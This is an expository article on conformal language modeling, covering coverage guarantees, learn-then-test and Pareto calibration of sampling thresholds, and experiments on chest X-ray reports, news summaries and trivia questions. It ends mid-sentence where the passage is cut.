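# Conformal language modeling: sets of generated answers with guaranteed coverage

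## Coverage guarantees and why generated text makes them hard

Conformal language modeling is a statistical method for taking a set of answers from a language model instead of a single answer, with a guarantee about how often the set contains an acceptable one. The user chooses a rate in advance, say 90%, and under certain assumptions about the data, at least that share of prompts will get a set containing an acceptable answer. The set returned for a prompt is called its prediction set, and the share of prompts whose set contains an acceptable answer is called the coverage. Both terms come from conformal prediction, a body of statistics that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for free text, with examples such as drafting a radiology report from a chest X-ray.

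A confidence score is the more familiar way to warn a user about a doubtful answer. It can be the probability that the model assigned to its own text, a percentage the model gives when prompted, or a measure of how far several sampled answers disagree in meaning (semantic entropy). These scores are easy to obtain but have no fixed relation to an error rate. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, points out that researchers validate stated confidence and semantic entropy by correlating them with errors, and that neither comes with a guarantee that holds when the model, prompt or subject changes. Quach and colleagues also cite evidence that raw probabilities are overconfident and that alignment training makes this worse.

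Even a reliable confidence score may not help much. If it is 40%, the answer is probably wrong, and the user has no alternatives to look at. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission*, argue that single guesses often can't be perfectly accurate, but a short list that probably contains a right answer is feasible and can be just as useful. For example, someone checking a factual claim needs only one article that settles it, and can skim five to find it. A list helps most when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Its length is also informative, since a good method returns longer lists for harder prompts.

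### Split conformal prediction

Most work uses a version called split conformal prediction. It requires a trained model, which it leaves unchanged, and a calibration set of examples that have known answers and were not used in training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains it with an image classifier, a model that assigns a probability to every label on a fixed list. The procedure has four steps.

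1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is large when label y fits input x badly. For the classifier, one minus the probability of y will do.
2. Compute this score for each of the n calibration examples, using the true label each time.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one at rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, counting from the smallest. Here α is the tolerated miss rate and the brackets mean "round up". Call the result q̂.
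4. For a new input x, return every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q̂.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so q̂ is the 90th smallest calibration score. If that score is 0.83, the prediction set for a new image contains every label with a probability of at least 0.17, which may be one label for a clear photograph and three or four for a blurred one.

The proof takes a few lines. The new image has a true label, and that label has a score, s_new, which nobody can see. The set contains the true label exactly when s_new ≤ q̂. Now line up all 100 scores, the 99 known ones and the hidden one. Assume that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. (Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, though exchangeable data need not be independent.) Then the hidden score is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places,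 and it falls in the lowest 90 with probability 90/100. In general, leaving ties aside,

P(Y_new ∈ C(X_new)) = P(s_new ≤ q̂) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

If no scores are tied, coverage also exceeds the 1 − α target by at most 1/(n + 1). Very strict targets need more data. With 99 examples and α = 0.005, the threshold would be the 100th of 99 scores, which doesn't exist, so the threshold is set to infinity and the method returns every possible label.

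The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is bad. Angelopoulos and Bates note that a score made of random noise still gives valid coverage, because the procedure then returns random sets of labels large enough to include the right one at the required rate, though such sets are worthless. Readers can therefore judge very little about a method from 90% coverage alone and also need to know the set size. The 90% is also an average over inputs. A method that always succeeds for a group making up 90% of the population and always fails for everyone else has 90% coverage.

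### Average and two-level guarantees

There is a second average hidden in the theorem. The probability runs over the new example and over the draw of the calibration set as well:

P(Y_new ∈ C(X_new)) ≥ 1 − α, over both draws.

This guarantee is an average over calibration sets, but a user has only one, and its threshold may be too low by chance. Vovk showed that, for independent examples and scores without ties, long-run coverage given the calibration set follows a Beta distribution. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. About 46% of calibration sets of this size therefore give long-run coverage below 90%, which is consistent with the theorem because it guarantees only the average. With 1,000 examples, Angelopoulos and Bates put the typical range at 0.88 to 0.92.

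The two-level guarantee deals with the bad luck separately:

P( P(Y_new ∈ C(X_new) | calibration set) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is the coverage on new inputs with this particular calibration set. The outer probability is the chance of drawing a calibration set that gives coverage of at least 1 − α. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of calibration sets must give coverage of 90% or better.

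The extra assurance requires larger sets. In the running example, a threshold set at the 90th smallest score has a 46% chance of being inadequate. At the 94th the chance is 6%, and only at the 95th does it fall below 5%, where average coverage is 95% and the sets are larger. A hospital that calibrates once and then uses the threshold for a year has good reason to accept larger sets, since it has to rely on the one calibration set it drew. Fisch and colleagues prove an average guarantee, while Quach and colleagues prove a two-level one.

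### From misses to other losses

Missing the answer altogether is only one way for a set to go wrong. A program that outlines a tumor in a scan may find most of it, and the natural measure of error is the fraction of tumor pixels left out. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the theory to cases like this. Let λ be a dial that makes the set larger as it rises, and let L_i(λ) be the loss on calibration example i, a number between 0 and 1 that never increases as the set grows. Conformal risk control picks the smallest λ for which

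(L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on a new example is then at most α. On tumor images with n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the average fraction missed over 1,000 random splits of the data was 0.0987.

The added 1 is the largest loss the unseen example could incur. If the inequality holds with that value, it also holds with the true loss, so the chosen λ is at least as cautious as the one a person would pick after seeing all n + 1 losses. That person's choice would not depend on the order of the examples, so by exchangeability the new example's expected loss under it is the average of the n + 1 losses, which is at most α. A more cautious λ can only lower that expected loss.

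Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rule allows at most nine misses in the calibration set. The smallest threshold that leaves at most nine scores above it is again the 90th smallest score.

Two conditions will matter for text. First, the loss must never rise as λ rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues show by example that the expected loss can otherwise come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever α the user chose. Second, the most cautious setting must always meet the target, as returning every label does for a classifier.

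*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the first condition with a requirement that the chosen setting stay stable when one example is dropped. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) removes that condition when the calibration set is large relative to the grid of candidate settings. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) improves on the standard rule even when both conditions hold. Quach and colleagues tune three thresholds at once using a different procedure, learn then test, which tests candidate settings one by one and does not need a loss that only falls.

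### What counts as a right answer

An image in a classification task has one true label, but a question usually has many good answers, and a dataset records only one or a few of them. Fisch and colleagues give the example of the claim "Michael Collins took part in the Apollo mission to the moon". The encyclopedia articles on Apollo 11, on Collins and on a 2019 film about the mission would each be enough to verify it. If the dataset happens to list the article on Collins, a method that must return that article has to return an unnecessarily large set of articles.

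Their remedy is the admission function, a rule that takes a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate, and gives 1 if the candidate is good enough and 0 if it is not. Candidates that get a 1 are admissible. The target becomes

P(at least one y in C(X_new) is admissible) ≥ 1 − α.

The only change to calibration is that each example now contributes the lowest score among all its admissible answers instead of the score of its recorded answer. The lowest score cannot exceed the recorded answer's score, so the threshold falls or stays the same, and Fisch and colleagues prove that the sets are on average no larger than before. In their experiments on fact-checking, question answering and drug discovery, a measure of efficiency across all miss rates improved by a factor of up to 4.6.

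Quach and colleagues took over this target for generated text. The admission function may be a person, a string comparison or another model; for X-ray reports, a program checks whether the findings in a draft match those in the radiologist's own report. Writing A_new for the admission function that belongs to the new prompt, their guarantee is

P( P(some y in C(X_new) has A_new(y) = 1 | calibration set) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

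The guarantee counts a set of eight reports as a success even if seven of them are wrong, and it doesn't identify the correct one. Any error in the admission function also carries over to the guarantee.

### What text breaks

Step 4 of the recipe checks every possible label and keeps those under the threshold. This is quick for 80 labels but infeasible for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens, and answers can be much longer.

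Generated answers are also hard to score because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer, but the model's probability is spread over these and many other wordings, so each can look improbable even when the content is nearly certain. A proper score would have to add up the probability of every valid wording. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) identifies this as the reason the usual score is intractable for free text, and why earlier work kept to restricted formats such as multiple choice. Nearly identical strings can also have different meanings. For example, deleting the "no" from "no edema" changes the diagnosis.

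Sampling from a language model replaces the space of all strings with a few dozen answers, which a computer can easily score and filter. But sampling is random, so the same prompt may produce a good set on one run and a bad one on another. Any coverage statement has to average over this randomness too, as *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) makes explicit.

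Worse, all the sampled answers may be wrong. A classifier can guarantee coverage by returning every label, but returning every sampled answer fails when none is admissible, so even the most cautious setting may miss the target. This also affects calibration. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) points out that the standard score for a calibration prompt is undefined when none of its sampled answers is admissible.

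### One token at a time

A natural way to avoid these difficulties is to apply conformal prediction to single tokens. The vocabulary is finite, and a model with accessible probabilities assigns a probability to every token in it, so predicting the next token is an ordinary classification problem.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, applied the idea to top-p sampling, a common way of generating text. It draws the next token from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. If the probabilities were accurate, a group with p = 0.9 would contain the word that actually comes next about 90% of the time. They tested this on OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, using 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. The models were overconfident at every level of certainty, especially where their predictions looked most certain, and the larger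 models were moderately more so. Conformal calibration corrects p for each degree of uncertainty, but calibrated and ordinary sampling scored about the same on two automatic measures of text quality. Neighboring words in a sentence are also not exchangeable, though the results were similar when the researchers used only one token per sentence.

A guarantee for each token gives a much weaker guarantee for the whole answer. Suppose each step keeps the right token with probability 0.99. If the steps are independent, all the right tokens in a 50-token answer are kept with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Without independence, the probability could be as low as 0.50. To reach 90% for the whole answer under independence, each step would have to succeed 99.8% of the time, which requires sets so large that they include many wrong tokens.

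The same arithmetic applies to beam search, which builds several candidate sequences in parallel and extends the most promising ones token by token. In *Conformal Autoregressive Generation*, Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez (2024) present a dynamic version that sets a separate threshold at every step. Calibration starts with the full set of examples, discards the lowest-scoring fraction α after the first token, and discards the same fraction of the remaining examples after each later token. After L steps, at least (1 − α)^L of the examples remain, and this is also the guaranteed coverage for a new sequence. They tested the method on adding integers (at most 5 tokens) and predicting the products of chemical reactions (at most 50).

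| Task | Level per token | Guaranteed coverage | Observed coverage | Mean number of sequences returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.961 | 10.4 |
| Addition | 0.95 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 1.8 |
| Reactions | 0.995 | 0.778 | 0.806 | 47 |
| Reactions | 0.99 | 0.605 | 0.693 | 4.1 |

Observed coverage exceeds the guarantee partly because many sequences end before the later thresholds apply. The last two rows are still discouraging, because raising the guarantee for reactions from 0.605 to 0.778 multiplied the number of sequences by more than eleven, and a sizable share of the sets held over 100.

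Deutschmann and colleagues also offer a simpler method, which runs an ordinary beam search and then trims the results with a calibrated threshold. This avoids the decay with length, but it cannot recover a correct sequence that the search missed. For reactions, a beam of ten contained the correct product 69.9% of the time, so no threshold could have raised coverage above 69.9%.

*COVER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later proposed calibrating the thresholds for all steps jointly against coverage of the whole sequence, which removes the factor (1 − α)^L. The paper gives a two-level bound but no experiments. The bound includes error terms that add up over the steps, so it seems that long answers would still need a lot of calibration data.

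These methods have a more basic problem with ordinary language. They are designed to keep one particular sequence, the recorded answer, and a set can lose it at the third word while still containing a good paraphrase. Targeting a single sequence is fine for sums and reaction products, where only one answer is right. Deutschmann and colleagues say that their approach suits such tasks, and that the approach of Quach and colleagues, which samples complete answers and judges each as a whole, works better for open-ended language.

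## How conformal language modeling samples, rejects and stops

Conformal language modeling draws complete answers from the model one at a time. After each draw it decides whether to keep the answer and whether to stop. Three thresholds control these decisions, and calibration looks for values that hold the miss rate at or below α.

### The sampling loop

The method needs three scoring functions. Q(x, y) estimates the quality of answer y to prompt x, for instance from the probability the model gave it. S(y, y′) measures how similar two answers are as text. F(C) is a confidence score for a whole set C, and should be high when the set probably contains an admissible answer. The thresholds are λ₁ for similarity, λ₂ for quality and λ₃ for set confidence, and a choice of all three values is a configuration. Given a configuration and a sampling budget k_max, Quach and colleagues build the prediction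 set for a prompt like this:

1. Start with an empty set C.
2. Draw an answer from the model.
3. If its quality is below λ₂, discard it and return to step 2.
4. If its similarity to any answer in C is above λ₁, discard it and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise add it to C.
6. If F(C) is at least λ₃, stop and return C. If not, return to step 2.

The loop also ends after k_max draws, and discarded answers count toward that budget.

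Here is an invented run in which F adds up the quality scores of the kept answers, with λ₁ = 0.8, λ₂ = 0.1 and λ₃ = 0.9.

| Draw | Quality | Highest similarity to a kept answer | Decision | F(C) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | none kept yet | Discard, low quality | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | none kept yet | Keep | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.93 | Discard, near-duplicate | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Keep | 0.70 |
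| 5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Keep and stop | 0.95 |

The user gets three answers from five draws. Draw 3 had the best quality score but is missing from the set, because the loop never replaces a kept answer with a better version. Quach and colleagues measure similarity with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, so two X-ray reports that differ only in the "no" before "edema" would be scored as almost identical. The loop would discard whichever came later, even if it was the correct one.

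Calibration accounts for such losses because a set counts as a success only if it still contains an admissible answer at the end. If every draw falls below λ₂, the loop returns an empty set, which is always a miss.

### If the success rate were known

Quach and colleagues motivate the stopping rule with a toy case. Suppose each draw is admissible with the same known probability p, independently of the others, and the loop discards nothing. Then k draws all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and this is at most α once

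k ≥ log α / log(1 − p).

So F can count the draws, and λ₃ is the right-hand side rounded up. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the right-hand side is 6.46, so λ₃ is seven draws. The probability that every draw fails is 11.8% with six draws and 8.2% with seven.

Nobody knows p for a real prompt, and it varies a lot between prompts. Suppose it is 0.55 for half of them and 0.05 for the other half. The average is still 0.3, but all seven draws now miss on 35% of prompts, nearly all of them hard ones. Most of the draws on easy prompts are unnecessary.

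A score based on the answers themselves can work better than a count. For example, one answer with a very high probability suggests an easy prompt, where the loop can stop early. Quach and colleagues therefore allow F to be any function of the set that doesn't depend on the calibration data, such as the sum of the quality scores, the best single score or the number of draws. F doesn't need to be an accurate probability, because calibration sets the threshold it must reach.

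### Why the quantile no longer works

Split conformal prediction finds the lowest threshold at which each calibration example's set succeeds, then sorts these thresholds. The same method would work here if λ₃ were the only threshold to tune, because raising λ₃ can only prolong sampling and enlarge the set.

With three thresholds, each calibration prompt has a region of successful configurations in three-dimensional space instead of a single lowest successful value, and there is no obvious way to sort these regions.

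Loosening a filter can also lose the right answer. If λ₁ is raised from 0.8 to 0.95 in the run above, the loop keeps draw 3, which raises F to 0.85. Draw 4 then raises F to 1.15, and the loop stops. If draw 5 was the only admissible answer, the loop now misses it, though it found it with the stricter filter. Conformal risk control doesn't help, because its standard form also has a single parameter and a loss that never rises as that parameter increases.

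### Learn then test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, removed both restrictions by treating calibration as a series of hypothesis tests. The user fixes a finite grid of configurations. For each configuration λ, the null hypothesis is that it misses too often:

H_λ: R(λ) > α,

where R(λ) is the probability that the loop returns a set with no admissible answer for a new prompt. A configuration therefore counts as unsafe until the data make that hard to believe. Rejecting the null hypothesis certifies it.

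For the test, run the loop with configuration λ on n calibration prompts and count the misses, m. Each prompt is a hit or a miss, independently of the others, so m has a binomial distribution. The p-value is the probability of m or fewer misses if the true miss rate were exactly α:

p_λ = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ m).

With n = 100 prompts, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, a configuration with a true miss rate of exactly 20% would have 20 misses on average. The probability of 13 or fewer misses would be 0.047, which is below δ, so a configuration with 13 misses passes. The probability of 14 or fewer would be 0.080, so a configuration with 14 misses fails. Certifying a miss rate of 20% therefore requires an observed rate of at most 13%. The margin shrinks with more data, and with 1,000 prompts about 178 misses (17.8%) are acceptable.

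This p-value is valid, meaning that an unsafe configuration gets a value of u or less with probability at most u. This holds because, if the true miss rate is above α, low miss counts are even rarer than the binomial distribution with rate α implies. An unsafe configuration therefore passes the test at δ = 0.05 at most 5% of the time.

Ten values for each of the three thresholds already make 1,000 configurations. If 20 of them were unsafe and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass with probability 64%. Tests on the same prompts are not independent, but the same problem arises. Learn then test therefore requires the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of certifying at least one unsafe configuration, to be at most δ.

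The simplest way to achieve this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of configurations. With 1,000 configurations, each needs a p-value of at most 0.00005. In the example with 100 prompts, the limit falls from 13 misses to five. A good configuration with a true miss rate of 10% would pass a single uncorrected test 88% of the time, but the corrected test only 6%.

All these tests can share one batch of samples, with k_max answers for each calibration prompt. Once the admission function has checked these answers, the loop can be replayed on them with every configuration. For 600 prompts and k_max = 20, this requires up to 12,000 checks. A program that compares strings can do them quickly, but a panel of radiologists would need weeks.

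### Testing in a fixed order

Fixed sequence testing avoids dividing δ. It tests the configurations in an order chosen beforehand, with the most promising first, and uses the full level δ for each test. It stops at the first failure and certifies only the configurations before it.

This is enough because the procedure can certify an unsafe configuration only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. If that one fails, testing stops and no later configuration is certified. The bound holds for a list of any length. In their experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that fixed sequence testing was much better than Bonferroni at finding safe configurations.

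However, a poor order can end the testing before it reaches useful settings. With one threshold, the natural order runs from cautious to permissive, but combinations of three thresholds have no natural order. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) proposed learning the order from part of the calibration data. Quach and colleagues use this procedure, called Pareto testing.

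1. Split the calibration prompts into ordering prompts and test prompts.
2. Estimate the miss rate and the cost of every configuration on the ordering prompts.
3. Drop any configuration if another one has both a lower miss rate and a lower cost. The rest form the Pareto frontier, on which a lower miss rate always costs more.
4. Compute p-values on the ordering prompts and sort the frontier from the smallest to the largest.
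5. Run fixed sequence testing in this order on the test prompts.

Another invented example shows the result for five configurations on the frontier, with 100 test prompts, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. The only quantity to minimize here is the mean set size.

| Configuration | Miss rate on ordering prompts | Mean set size | Misses on test prompts | p-value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 9.1 | 8 | 0.001 | Certified |
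| B | 9% | 6.4 | 10 | 0.006 | Certified |
| C | 12% | 4.8 | 13 | 0.047 | Certified |
| D | 14% | 4.1 | 15 | 0.129 | Fails, testing stops |
| E | 16% | 3.2 | 13 | 0.047 | Never tested |

A configuration with a miss rate of 13% and a mean size of 5.5 would not appear in the table, because C has a lower miss rate and a smaller mean size. E has as few misses on the test prompts as C and returns smaller sets, but the user can't choose it because the proof depends on stopping at the first failure.

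The proof also depends on fixing the order before looking at the test prompts. Otherwise the configurations that happened to do well on those prompts would move to the front. The first unsafe configuration might then owe its position to a miss count that was low by luck, and its chance of passing could be far greater than δ.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested what happens without a family-wise correction. They sped up a text classifier by skipping parts of its computation, with 6,480 configurations to choose from and δ = 0.1. On a dataset of question-answer pairs, methods without the correction exceeded the risk limit more often than the permitted 10% of the time. Pareto testing stayed within that 10% and saved only slightly less computation.

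The split leaves less data for the tests. In Quach and colleagues' experiments, a third of the calibration prompts were used only for the ordering. Pareto testing is not specific to text, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) applies it to locating several sound sources at once.

### Picking the cheapest certified configuration

Several configurations may pass. Quach and colleagues then choose the one with the lowest average, over the calibration prompts, of

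ρ₁ · |C| + ρ₂ · max(S − S*, 0) / S.

In this formula, |C| is the number of answers returned, S is now the number of draws, and S* is the draw that gave the first admissible answer. The fraction is the share of draws made after sampling could have stopped. Both weights are 0.5 in the paper's experiments. In the five-draw run above, |C| is 3. If draw 2 gave the first admissible answer, the fraction is 3/5 and the total is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.8.

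The two terms are on different scales, since the fraction of excess draws is always below 1 but the set size can reach 20 with the paper's sampling budget. With equal weights, one more answer in the set adds more to the objective than any amount of wasted sampling could. Minimizing the objective therefore mostly keeps sets small, and someone who pays for each draw should probably increase ρ₂.

This choice uses the calibration data a second time, which looks like the very mistake that the separate ordering prompts prevent. It is safe because the tests give a guarantee about all certified configurations at once:

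P( R(λ) ≤ α for every certified λ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

If every configuration on the list is safe, the one the user picks is safe too, whatever the reason for picking it. In the example, the user may choose C for its small sets because C was already on the certified list, which does not include E.

### The theorem and its proof

Quach and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen configuration has a miss rate of at most α on new prompts. The theorem assumes that each prompt, together with its admission function, is drawn independently from the same distribution.

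The proof follows from the steps above. For a fixed configuration λ, the loop runs separately on each calibration prompt with its own random draws, so the hits and misses are independent and each miss has probability R(λ). The miss count is therefore binomial, and the p-value is valid. With valid p-values, fixed sequence testing gives a guarantee that covers all certified configurations at once, including the chosen one.

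The randomness of sampling needs no special treatment because R(λ) averages over the model's draws as well as over prompts. An unlucky run on an easy prompt counts as a miss like any other. For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't apply to repeated runs on one particular prompt.

As in ordinary conformal prediction, the guarantee holds even when the scores are poor, but poor scores lead to large sets or no certified configuration. The binomial count requires independence, a stronger assumption than the exchangeability that suffices for the quantile proof.

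A two-level guarantee also implies a guarantee on average coverage. Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024), in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, show that this average is at least (1 − α)(1 − δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set gives coverage of at least 1 − α, and otherwise coverage is at least zero. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 85.5%. Actual average coverage will normally be higher, because an unlucky calibration set usually gives coverage slightly below 1 − α rather than zero.

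### When calibration fails

Sometimes even the first configuration in the order fails. The user then has to decline the task, because the trivial fallback set would contain every possible string.

When no configuration can meet the target α, k_max is usually too small. The most cautious configuration discards nothing and never stops early, so it returns all k_max draws. Suppose k_max is 20 and, for 15% of prompts, none of the 20 draws is admissible. Then no configuration can have a miss rate below 15%, however well the scores work. The resulting 85% limit on coverage is called the coverage ceiling. The useful range of α also has an upper limit. If the model's first answer is wrong for 45% of prompts, returning just that answer already satisfies any α of 0.45 or more, so only values between 0.15 and 0.45 are of interest.

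Even the lower end of this range can't be reached with finite data, because the test passes only when the observed miss rate is below α by some margin. With 15 misses on 100 test prompts, the smallest α that passes at δ = 0.05 is about 0.22. With 150 misses on 1,000 prompts, it is about 0.17.

Very strict targets can fail for lack of data alone. A configuration with no misses on n test prompts has a p-value of (1 − α)ⁿ, which must be at most δ. For δ = 0.05, this requires at least 59 test prompts when α = 0.05 and at least 299 when α = 0.01.

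To measure how often the method fails, Kladny and colleagues calibrated it 300 times on random samples of 600 prompts, aiming for average coverage of 70%, then repeated this with half the sampling budget.

| Task | Failed calibrations, k_max = 20 | Failed calibrations, k_max = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0% | 2.0% |
| News summaries | 2.3% | 20.7% |
| Chest X-ray reports | 24.0% | 81.7% |

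A smaller budget halves the number of X-ray reports and summaries that someone has to judge. But it made the method nearly unusable for the X-ray reports, even with a fairly modest target and a more lenient test of admissibility than the one Quach and colleagues used.

A failed calibration, which certifies no configuration, doesn't violate the theorem, because the theorem only requires every certified configuration to be safe. A method that failed every time would satisfy the guarantee, so a fair comparison of methods includes the failure rate along with coverage and set size. The guarantee also requires the user to choose α beforehand. Relaxing it from 0.1 to 0.15 after a failure and trying again on the same prompts adds another test, which the theorem doesn't cover.

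Researchers disagree about how to describe this limit. According to *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), methods of this kind give valid sets only for coverage levels up to the model's "few-shot accuracy", which here seems to mean its success rate within a few samples. Quach and colleagues argue that the limit restricts how widely their method applies but does not make it invalid. Their description is more accurate, because beyond the limit the method normally returns nothing, and any sets it does return keep their guarantee. Under either description, a user who needs 95% coverage cannot get it from a model that can reach only 85%.

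Raising k_max helps only if the model gives admissible answers a reasonable probability on the hard prompts, and it increases the computation those prompts require. Quach and colleagues recommend choosing k_max on separate development data, taking into account the largest acceptable number of draws. Lowering k_max after calibration would void the guarantee, because the loop might then stop before reaching the answer that made a set succeed.

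### Is it conformal prediction?

Kladny and colleagues write in a footnote that the method, despite its name, is "not based on conformal prediction in a strict sense". They are right about how it works, because Quach and colleagues test configurations of a sampling procedure instead of ranking calibration scores. But Quach and colleagues present their work as an extension of conformal prediction.

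With only one threshold, the method is much closer to split conformal prediction. With the numbers used earlier for split conformal prediction, n = 99, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the binomial test allows up to four misses. Fixed sequence testing starts from the most cautious threshold and ends at the lowest one with no more than four calibration scores above it. This is the 95th smallest score, the same threshold that split conformal prediction needs for a two-level guarantee. Conformal language modeling differs mainly because it tunes three thresholds together, which also makes the ordering prompts necessary.

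### What the method needs from the model

Quach and colleagues write in their abstract that the method works with "any LM API that supports sampling". In their introduction, they add that the model should also supply the likelihood of each answer it produces. Many commercial services return text without these likelihoods, so they don't meet this second requirement.

The theorem needs only samples, but the main scores in the experiments also use the model's likelihoods. There, the quality score Q is the model's own likelihood, adjusted for length. The quality filter depends on Q, as do the two set scores based on the sum of the qualities and on the best one. A user without likelihoods can count draws and discard near-duplicates by their wording, or take Q from another source, such as a second model that grades the answers. The guarantee would still hold, but the sets may be larger. On trivia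 questions, plain counting gave sets more than twice as large on average as the likelihood-based scores did. The abstract is therefore correct about coverage, but a user who can only sample shouldn't expect the small sets that Quach and colleagues obtained with likelihoods.

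## Conformal language modeling tested on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks that differ in answer length and in how easily a program can check the answers. For all three, they set the sampling budget k_max to 20 and δ to 0.05, and varied α over the range each model could reach.

### Models and admission rules

The radiology task used MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. Quach and colleagues joined an image encoder (a Vision Transformer) to the text generator GPT2-small and trained the pair on 176,078 X-rays. They judged each draft report with CheXbert, a program that labels each of 14 conditions in a report as positive, negative, uncertain or blank. A draft is admissible only if all 14 labels match those CheXbert gives the radiologist's report.

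For the news task, the researchers fine-tuned T5-XL, a model with about three billion parameters, to summarize articles from CNN and the Daily Mail (the CNN/DM dataset). A summary is admissible if its ROUGE-L score against the human-written one is at least 0.35, on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same order. They chose this threshold after checking examples by hand.

The third task was TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. LLaMA-13B answered them without fine-tuning or reference texts, using 32 solved examples in its prompt. A program cut each answer at the first line break, comma or period, converted it to lowercase, removed articles and punctuation, and accepted it only if it exactly matched a listed answer. The cut would turn "St. Louis" into "St", so some correct answers were probably marked wrong.

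Rejecting good answers during calibration doesn't break the guarantee. Quach and colleagues prove that if the calibration rule never accepts an answer that a better judge would reject, the guarantee also holds by the better judge's standard. A stricter rule does make the sets larger and some values of α unreachable. Exact matching comes close to meeting the proof's condition, but CheXbert labels and word overlap don't, because they can also accept bad answers.

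### How much data each trial used

The results are averages over 100 trials. Each trial used 10% of the prompts to order the configurations, 20% to test them and 70% to measure how the chosen configuration performed. Another 4,000 prompts per task, separate from the calibration data, were used to develop and compare scores.

| Task | Ordering prompts | Test prompts | Evaluation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
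| X-ray reports | 1,566 | 3,132 | 10,961 |
| Trivia questions | 1,467 | 2,934 | 10,268 |
| News summaries | 749 | 1,498 | 5,243 |

These large calibration sets make the method look better than it would with little data. At α = 0.3, the test allows an observed miss rate of about 28.6% with 3,132 prompts but only 22% with 100. Kladny and colleagues used just 600 calibration prompts when they measured how often calibration fails.

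For X-ray reports, calibration uses 4,698 prompts with 20 drafts each. Judging these drafts, about 94,000 in total, is practical only because CheXbert labels them automatically.

The X-ray prompts also may not be independent, as the analysis assumes. They came from a pool of 19,658 studies of 6,053 patients, an average of more than three per patient. If the trials split the pool by study, as the description suggests, many patients had X-rays in both the calibration and the evaluation data. The method probably succeeds or fails on two X-rays of the same patient together more often than on two unrelated ones, so 3,132 test prompts carry less information than the binomial test assumes. The trials would also provide weaker evidence about performance at a hospital whose patients are all new to the system.

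### Four ways to decide when to stop

Quach and colleagues compared four versions of the set score F, which tells the loop when to stop:

- FIRST-K counts the answers and rejects nothing, so every prompt gets the same number of answers.
- FIRST-K+REJECT counts the draws but discards near-duplicates.
- MAX takes the highest quality score among the kept answers.
- SUM adds up the quality scores of the kept answers.

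All four methods met the guarantee on average, with a mean miss rate that often matched the target and never exceeded it on any task. MAX, SUM and FIRST-K+REJECT stayed just below the target, so they left little of the permitted miss rate unused. FIRST-K left more unused, probably because it has only 20 possible settings. For example, if three answers miss on 31% of prompts and four miss on 27%, a user who tolerates 30% has to take four.

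The two-level guarantee allows up to 5% of calibration sets to produce a miss rate above α, so a direct check would count how many of the 100 trials exceeded α. The plots instead give the mean and standard deviation over the trials, which fit the theorem well but are a weaker test of it than a count would be.

The scores differed much more in efficiency, which Quach and colleagues compared by averaging each measure of it over the useful range of α. On trivia questions, the sets from MAX and SUM were on average less than half as large as those from FIRST-K.

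Much of that gain may come from removing duplicates. If LLaMA answers "Sinclair Lewis" in six of eight draws, FIRST-K counts all six toward the size of the set, whereas a method with a duplicate filter keeps one. FIRST-K+REJECT also stops after a fixed number of draws, but its sets were about as small as those of MAX and SUM. It may have used the quality filter as well, since Quach and colleagues list it among the methods with access to the model's likelihoods. The comparison therefore doesn't show how small the sets would be without that filter, as when a model returns only text.

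On X-ray reports and news summaries, FIRST-K's set sizes were competitive at every achievable α. A likely reason is that likelihood is a poor guide to the quality of a long text. The quality score is

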